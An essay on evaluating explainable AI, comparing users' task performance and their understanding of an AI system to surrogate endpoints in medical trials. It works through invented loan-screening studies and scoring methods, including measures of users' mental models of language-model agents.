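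An example from breast cancer shows the difference. Drug treatment before surgery leaves some patients with no detectable invasive cancer, which doctors call a pathological complete response. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) describes an analysis of 12 trials with 11,955 patients. Patients with a complete response had later events such as relapse or death at less than half the rate in other patients (a hazard ratio of 0.44). Yet a treatment's effect on complete responses explained only 3% of the variation between trials in its effect on those events, and the top of the 95% interval was only 25%. Twelve trials are not many, and critics pointed out that they compared very different treatments.

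Buyse and colleagues give three reasons why this can happen, and each has a counterpart in XAI:

| Reason | In medicine | With an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Another route | The treatment affects survival without going through the surrogate | The explanation improves performance without improving understanding |
| A common cause | Low-risk patients do better on both measures | Motivated users both learn more and perform better |
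| A response to the surrogate | Doctors give stronger treatment to patients who respond poorly | Managers give extra training to users who score poorly |

The first reason is a particular concern with AI because performance, the surrogate, is supposed to result from understanding, but other things can improve it too. In medicine, the surrogate is ideally a step toward the real outcome.

Suppose that 85% of the loan AI's recommendations are correct. Some users see only the recommendation, while others also see a confident paragraph that would sound plausible whatever the AI had decided. The paragraph teaches them nothing about the AI, but they accept more of its recommendations, right and wrong. Here are three typical users from each group:

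| Questions about the AI answered correctly | No explanation: correct recommendations accepted, wrong ones rejected | No explanation: joint accuracy | Explanation: correct recommendations accepted, wrong ones rejected | Explanation: joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 10 | 80%, 20% | 71.0% | 88%, 10% | 76.3% |
| 5 of 10 | 80%, 50% | 75.5% | 88%, 40% | 80.8% |
| 8 of 10 | 80%, 80% | 80.0% | 88%, 70% | 85.3% |

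Within each group, users who understand more always perform better. The explanation raises average accuracy by 5.3 points, but it leaves average understanding at 5 of 10 and makes users worse at catching the AI's mistakes. Without an explanation, each additional understanding question answered correctly goes with 1.5 more points of accuracy. A researcher who used this relation to estimate understanding from accuracy would wrongly conclude that the explanation had taught users the answers to about 3.5 more questions.

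Eliciting mental models from 12 of the participants, six from each group, would probably not show whether the groups differ in understanding. With groups that small, the researcher has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 1.8 standard deviations, which is very large. Failing to find a difference would therefore be weak evidence that the groups understand the system equally well.

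In the worst case, the surrogate improves while the real outcome gets worse. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* describes a drug that reduced irregular heartbeats, which doctors associated with cardiac death. Regulators approved it, but later trials showed that it increased the risk of cardiac death. Similarly, an explanation could improve users' performance but worsen their understanding if it replaced their accurate doubts about an AI with a simple, false account and led them to accept more correct recommendations.

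### When performance could stand in for understanding

Surrogates sometimes work. In eight trials of treatment after surgery for HER2-positive breast cancer, Buyse and colleagues report that effects on disease-free survival explained 85% of the variation in effects on overall survival. Using disease-free survival as the outcome might halve the time to a trial's analysis.

*Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment and reimbursement of treatments* describes three levels of evidence for a surrogate: a plausible biological link, an association within individuals, and an association between treatment effects across trials. For performance to stand in for understanding of an AI, the first level would require a task that people can't do well without knowing about the system, such as diagnostic cases with a separate score for the user's own decisions. The second would require that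 people who do better at this task also give better accounts of the AI. The third would require that, across several randomised experiments, the explanations that improve performance most also improve understanding most.

Meeting that last requirement takes a lot of work. In ten experiments with two groups of 30 people each, researchers would have to elicit and score 600 mental models, and they would still get only a rough estimate of each explanation's effect. This could be worthwhile for a company that expects to test dozens of explanations for one system, but for a researcher planning one or two studies, it would take more work than the surrogate saves.

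Existing experiments don't meet the requirement. People who learned more about CoAuthor wrote letters with more errors, while those who learned more about the music recommender adjusted it more successfully. The studies also used different systems and tasks, so a researcher can't simply combine their results.

Even if performance and understanding improved together across experiments, that by itself would not show that performance can stand in for understanding. *Evaluating the basis for use of advanced stage as a surrogate endpoint*, a simulation study of cancer screening, found that effects on a surrogate and on deaths can be correlated across trials even when the surrogate is invalid. With an AI, this could happen if longer explanations taught people more and, separately, made them work more carefully. A short explanation that only made people more careful would improve performance without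 improving understanding.

If performance and understanding correlate strongly across people, performance scores are enough for some narrower purposes. Doctors can use a complete response to judge a patient's outlook even if it is a poor guide to which treatment is better. Likewise, a company could use performance scores to decide which users to interview or train first, without assuming that an explanation that raises the scores has taught people anything.

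A surrogate that works now may stop working. In an analysis of 10 trials in advanced colorectal cancer, the effect of treatment on the time before the disease got worse explained 98% of the variation in its effect on survival. In a later analysis of 22 trials, it explained 46%. Buyse and colleagues suggest that the figure fell because patients had more effective treatments available once their disease had worsened.

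A change to the AI could have a similar effect. If an update to a feed broke the correlations that had made wrong rules work, some people's prediction scores would fall even though they understood the feed as well as before. Researchers also need to check again whether performance can stand in for understanding when the users are new, because performance may reflect knowledge in a mixed group but depend mostly on care among people who know about the same amount.

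Researchers who test a new explanation need to check again whether performance improves with understanding, even if the AI and its users stay the same. Suppose earlier experiments all tested diagrams of how the loan AI weighs income and debt, and understanding and performance improved together. Researchers could not assume that both would also improve with a message telling users that the AI is right 85% of the time. The message might raise users' scores by persuading them to accept more recommendations, without helping them recognise the 15% that are wrong.

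## How to design an evaluation that combines several methods

Whether a message that only raises users' scores is a good explanation depends on what explanations are for, and researchers disagree about this.

### Judging explanations by decisions or by understanding

One side judges an explanation by whether people make better decisions with it. *Measure Utility, Gain Trust* (Davis, Glenski and colleagues, 2020) argues that explanations have no intrinsic value, so researchers should measure how well people do a task with and without them. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) turns this idea into a formal method. The researcher specifies the possible actions, the unknown fact that determines which action is right, how likely each possibility is beforehand, and a score for every outcome. For a loan officer, the possible actions are to approve or refuse, and the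 unknown fact is whether the applicant would repay.

Guo and colleagues then ask how well an ideal decision-maker could do. This person would gain nothing from a typical explanation, because the software computes it from the application and the recommendation, and an ideal decision-maker already uses both fully. Such an explanation can therefore help only people who miss something in the information they already have. Researchers can estimate how much people miss by first having them do the task without the explanation.

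An explanation may fail to improve people's accuracy if it adds little to what they can already judge for themselves. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. People did this poorly on their own, and highlighting the words that influenced the AI raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points. In another experiment, people judged whether product reviews were positive, and no explanation changed accuracy by more than about 2 points. People's own judgments already captured most of the useful information in those explanations, so a pilot study without explanations would have shown little room for improvement.

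The best argument for this position is that "better decisions" has a definite meaning once the researcher specifies the task. Understanding is harder to define. *Information That Matters* (2024) notes that there is no general view of what is most important to understand about an AI system, or of how to evaluate that understanding.

But people can make better decisions without learning anything true about the AI. In the fake review experiment, highlighting random words raised accuracy by 7 points, a gain not clearly smaller than the one from real highlighting. The random highlighting may have made people read more carefully. The gain is useful if the aim is to catch fake reviews, but it would not support a claim that people understood the AI.

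The other side holds that understanding is the goal. *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2020) argues that the search for explainable AI should become part of a broader project on understanding. The practical argument for this view is that a test can't include every case that matters. *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (Speith, Crook and colleagues, 2024) says that understanding is usually a means to something else, such as fairness, but that people can oversee a system only if some of them understand it.

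Article 14 of the EU AI Act similarly requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. In the European Commission's text, overseers must be able "to properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of the system. The article takes effect in December 2027 for one group of high-risk systems.

A commenter on Jessica Hullman's blog post *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?* argued that people are owed an explanation whether or not it improves decisions, because it is disrespectful to subject someone to an algorithm that nobody can explain. In the commenter's example, a loan officer learns that an AI rejected an applicant because being trans made the applicant's job less secure, and approves the loan anyway. If the test counts only repayment, approving the loan could lower the officer's score even though it may have been the right thing to do.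 Hullman agreed that a fuller account should cover cases where researchers have specified the wrong decision problem.

Researchers can answer some of these objections by adding cases to the test or by penalising unfair refusals. Guo and colleagues also suggest trying a range of scoring rules when the right one is uncertain. But researchers can only add cases they have thought of. People's mental models of the system provide some evidence about the remaining cases, since a false belief can suggest where someone will go wrong.

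Measuring performance alone is enough when the claim is only about performance and the test resembles the cases people will meet. Boge points out in *Understanding (and) Machine Learning's Black Box Explanation Problems* that in medicine the ultimate aim of explaining an AI may be to save lives, but in law it may be to establish responsibility. A hospital could choose between two displays by comparing patients' outcomes, but a court could not tell from a manager's accuracy whether the manager knew why the AI had rejected someone.

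### Planning the study

Suppose a lender wants its staff to catch mistakes by a loan-screening model. This example and its results below are invented. The researchers recruit 120 users and randomly assign 60 to each of two explanations. One shows the model's calculation, and the other shows three similar past applicants and whether they repaid. Everyone makes decisions and predictions, and 12 people also draw and explain how the model works.

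The researchers begin by stating what a user needs to know. Speith and colleagues list six kinds of ability that can help with this step: recognising what an output means, assessing whether it is adequate, predicting what the system will do, intervening in it, explaining it and designing it. The lender's staff mainly need to assess recommendations, while a developer who has to fix an unfair model needs to intervene. Users also need to know how the system fails. Hoffman, Jalaeian and colleagues note in *Evaluating machine-generated explanations* (2023) that examples of failures help users rule out wrong ideas about how an AI works.

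Next, the researchers write a reference model, the list of correct statements against which they will score people's accounts:

1. The model divides monthly debt payments by monthly income.
2. It recommends approval if the result is below 40%, and refusal otherwise.
3. For self-employed people, it counts everything the business takes in as income, without subtracting costs.
4. It therefore approves some self-employed people who can't afford the loan.
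5. It uses the figures on the form without checking them against pay slips.
6. It therefore approves some people whose pay slips show a lower income.

Researchers then choose methods that fail in different ways. People's decisions depend on how closely they pay attention and how much they rely on the AI, their predictions can be correct even when they use a wrong rule, and their drawings and explanations depend on how well they express themselves. In the CoAuthor study, for example, people who had watched the longer video did worse on a quiz item saying that CoAuthor "does not rely on AI". But in the interviews, everyone recognised that it was an AI system, so Rismani and colleagues suspect that some people had missed the word "not". A second quiz with similar wording might have repeated the error.

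The prediction task has 20 ordinary cases and 10 diagnostic ones. In the diagnostic cases, someone who thinks the model goes by income alone will predict the wrong decision. For example, the model refuses an applicant who earns $6,000 a month and pays $3,000 towards debts, but approves one who earns $1,500 and pays $150. The decision task has 40 applications, and the model is wrong about six. It approves three self-employed people with high costs and three people whose pay slips contradict their forms.

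Some users might correctly predict the AI's decisions in the diagnostic cases by judging for themselves who can afford a loan. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) avoided this problem by having 200 people predict an AI's outputs in a task where they had no prior knowledge. A study of real lending can't eliminate prior knowledge, but random assignment should make it about equal in the two groups.

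The order of the tasks matters because each one can teach people something. People make decisions first, since making predictions might lead them to study the explanations more closely than they normally would. They then make predictions without feedback or explanations, because the displayed calculation would give away the answer. After that, the 12 explain the model in their own words, then draw it, and see any list of its parts last.

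Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, also removed explanations before their test. They had 189 people practise choosing when to claim Social Security, the US state pension, and then choose for new cases without help. People who had practised with informative explanations made smaller errors than people who had seen empty ones, though the two groups found their explanations equally satisfying. The first group had therefore remembered something useful, but it could have been about pensions rather than the AI.

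The researchers select the 12 interviewees before the study starts, drawing three new and three experienced users at random from each condition. They invite the interviewees only after the main tasks, so that nobody studies harder because they expect an interview.

Two raters then check each account against the six statements, without knowing the person's scores or which explanation they saw. Someone else first removes remarks from the transcripts that would reveal the explanation. In the CoAuthor study, one researcher rated the quality of all 48 letters and a second rated half of them, but with only 12 accounts both raters can do everything. A common measure of their agreement is Cohen's kappa:

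kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Twelve people and six statements give 72 judgments. If the raters agree on 64 (89%) and each marks half of the statements as present, they would agree on 50% by chance, so kappa is (0.89 − 0.50) / 0.50, or 0.78. Rismani and colleagues used a version of kappa that gives partial credit for close ratings and reported values between 0.70 and 0.85.

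Finally, the researchers decide what will count as agreement between performance and understanding. They call performance high if a person gets at least 34 of the 40 decisions right, and a mental model good if it contains at least four of the six statements. The measures agree if at least 10 of the 12 people have both high performance and a good mental model, or neither. If the measures were unrelated and each split people evenly, this would happen by chance about 2% of the time. Even with 10 matches, the true rate of agreement could be from 52% to 98%.

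### What each measure adds

Here are the invented averages for the 60 people in each condition:

| Average per person | Calculation | Similar applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendations accepted, out of 34 | 30 | 32.5 |
| Wrong recommendations rejected, out of 6 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Correct decisions, out of 40 | 33 | 34 |
| Correct ordinary predictions, out of 20 | 17 | 17 |
| Correct diagnostic predictions, out of 10 | 7.5 | 4 |

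A study that counted only correct decisions would favour the similar applicants, by 85% to 82.5%. If the scores in each group have a standard deviation of 2, the 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.3 to 1.7 decisions, so the difference is probably not due to chance. But anyone could get 85% by accepting every recommendation.

The ranking also depends on what mistakes cost. All six wrong recommendations are approvals. Suppose that the correct recommendations people reject are also approvals, and that a bad loan costs the lender three times as much as refusing a good applicant. People who see the calculation refuse four good applicants and grant three bad loans, at a cost of 4 + 3 × 3 = 13. The others refuse 1.5 good applicants and grant 4.5 bad loans, at a cost of 1.5 + 3 × 4.5 = 15. Showing the calculation is now better, and this holds whenever a bad loan costs more than about 1.7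 times as much as refusing a good applicant. Accepting every recommendation would cost 18.

The ordinary predictions do not differ between the explanations. The diagnostic predictions suggest that more people learned the rule from the calculation, and that many who saw similar applicants relied on income.

The drawings and interviews help explain individual results. Here are three of the 12 people:

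| | Ada | Ben | Cara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Calculation | Similar applicants | Calculation |
| Correct recommendations accepted, out of 34 | 30 | 34 | 27 |
| Wrong recommendations rejected, out of 6 | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| Correct decisions, out of 40 | 35 | 34 | 29 |
| Correct ordinary predictions, out of 20 | 18 | 18 | 19 |
| Correct diagnostic predictions, out of 10 | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Reference statements in their account, out of 6 | 5 | 0 | 4 |
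| False statements | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Judging by their decisions, Ada and Ben understand the model about equally well and Cara doesn't. All three do about equally well on the ordinary predictions. But Cara gets all the diagnostic cases right, and Ben gets nearly all of them wrong. Ben's drawing has arrows from income and from pay slips to approval, and both arrows are false.

Cara explains the rule correctly but says 40% is too lenient, so she refuses anyone whose debt payments take more than 30% of their income. Her low score comes mostly from her own lending standards. She also believes the model has checked the pay slips, and she misses all three applicants whose pay slips contradict their forms. Ada doesn't know how the model calculates self-employed income, but she knows it makes mistakes with these applicants, and she catches all three.

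Nine of the 12 people say that the model checks pay slips. The researchers go back to the decisions and find that people in both groups caught an average of only 0.5 of the three pay slip errors. The false belief would explain why. None of the prediction cases tested for it, so the researchers would have missed it without the interviews. They can now add a sentence about pay slips to both explanations and ask a larger group of users what they believe.

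The 12 people are much less useful for comparing the two explanations, because only six saw each one. Suppose that five of the six who saw the calculation mention the ratio of debt to income, compared with one of the six who saw similar applicants. A split at least this uneven would happen about 8% of the time if the explanations made no difference. The diagnostic predictions from all 120 people are much better evidence for this comparison.

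Performance and understanding match for only six of the 12 people, so the study fails the researchers' test of agreement. If the researchers redefine high performance as catching at least three of the six mistakes, Ben becomes a low performer, and the number of matches rises to 10. That is arguably a better measure, since the lender wanted staff to catch mistakes. But changing the measure after seeing the results makes the agreement much less convincing, so the researchers should have chosen it at the start.

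The design also lacks a group that saw recommendations without explanations, although Davis and colleagues recommend including one. It can therefore compare the two explanations but can't show that either is better than none.

### What the combinations mean

Ada, Ben and Cara represent three of the four possible combinations of performance and understanding. Each has several likely causes:

| Performance | Mental model | Likely causes | Follow-up test |
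|---|---|---|---|
| High | Good | Understanding improves performance, or motivated people do well on both measures | Teach a random half one more fact about the AI. If understanding helps, they will do better on the cases it concerns |
| High | Poor | People accept what an accurate AI recommends, use a wrong rule that fits the cases, or know more than they can say | Test cases where the AI is wrong and cases where the suspected rule fails. People who accept everything will fail the former, people with the wrong rule will fail the latter, and people who know more than they can say should pass both |
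| Low | Good | People don't notice when their knowledge applies, follow their own standards, or repeat the explanation without understanding it | Point out what is unusual about a case, then ask what the AI will do and what they would do. People who had only failed to notice will get both right, people with other standards will get only the prediction right, and people who were repeating the explanation will struggle with the prediction |
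| Low | Poor | The explanation didn't teach people about the AI, or the task is too hard even for people who understand it | Teach the reference statements directly and repeat both measures. If accounts improve but decisions don't, the task is the problem |

Before looking for causes, researchers should check how close people are to the cut-offs. Ben got exactly 34 decisions right, so one more mistake would have put him among the low performers.

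### Agents and language models

Six statements describe the invented loan model, but nobody can write such a list for a language model. Agents, which use language models to carry out multi-step tasks, are even harder to describe because they act across a user's files, applications and the web, as Sanchez and colleagues point out. AI features can also make a familiar product harder to understand. Hoefer (2025) uses a calendar with such features to discuss the new difficulties people face in forming mental models of these systems.

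The reference model can still include facts that researchers can check, such as which files a coding agent can read, where it sends them and which actions need the user's approval. Mistakes about these facts are often the harmful ones, as when a user wrongly thinks an agent can't read their password files.

For behaviour that varies, researchers can use frequencies in place of a rule. Suppose they ask an agent to tidy the same folder 50 times, and it asks before deleting anything in 41 of the runs (82%). A user who knows the agent's habits perfectly and always predicts that it will ask will still be wrong 18% of the time. It is better to have users state a probability, q, and to score the squared difference between q and what happens, counting 1 if the agent asks and 0 if it doesn't. The expected score, where lower is better, is

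0.82 × (1 − q)² + 0.18 × q²

A user who predicts an 82% chance that the agent will ask has an expected score of 0.148, compared with 0.18 for a user who says 100% and 0.25 for one who says 50%. The scoring rule is proper, meaning that people do best by stating what they really believe. Guo and colleagues recommend such rules for studying beliefs.

Suppose an update makes the agent ask only 40% of the time. A user who still says 82% has an expected score of 0.416, although their belief was accurate for the version they used. Researchers should therefore use one version throughout a study, save its settings and outputs, and score people against the version they used. After an update, they need to repeat the 50 runs before relying on old results. Small changes may be due to chance, since 41 out of 50 is compatible with a true rate between about 69% and 90%.

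Researchers can also build a system for which they know the correct answer. Guo and colleagues trained one language model on data that included toxic comments and another on data without them. A separate language model, standing in for people, then judged from information about a model's internal features whether that model had been trained on toxic comments. Showing the judge the five most important features raised its accuracy by 4 points, but this doesn't show how well people would do.

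*A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) tested people by asking which of several goals an agent was pursuing. Participants' confidence was very weakly related to their accuracy, so confidence ratings could not replace the test. Researchers could adapt this method to a language model agent by giving it an instruction hidden from users, such as to prefer the cheapest supplier. They would first run the agent repeatedly to check that it follows the instruction, then ask users what it is trying to do.

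Davis and colleagues suggest showing people outputs from several models and then asking which model produced a new output. Using two versions of the same language model would test whether users have noticed what an update changed.

Holstein and Satzger (2025) point out in *Development of Mental Models in Human-AI Collaboration* that research has generally treated the human decision-maker as fixed, although people's mental models develop as they keep using a system. Researchers therefore need to elicit mental models more than once. If they questioned the same 12 people each time, those people would learn to think about the system in ways that other users don't. With 120 users, they could question a different 12 in each of ten rounds.
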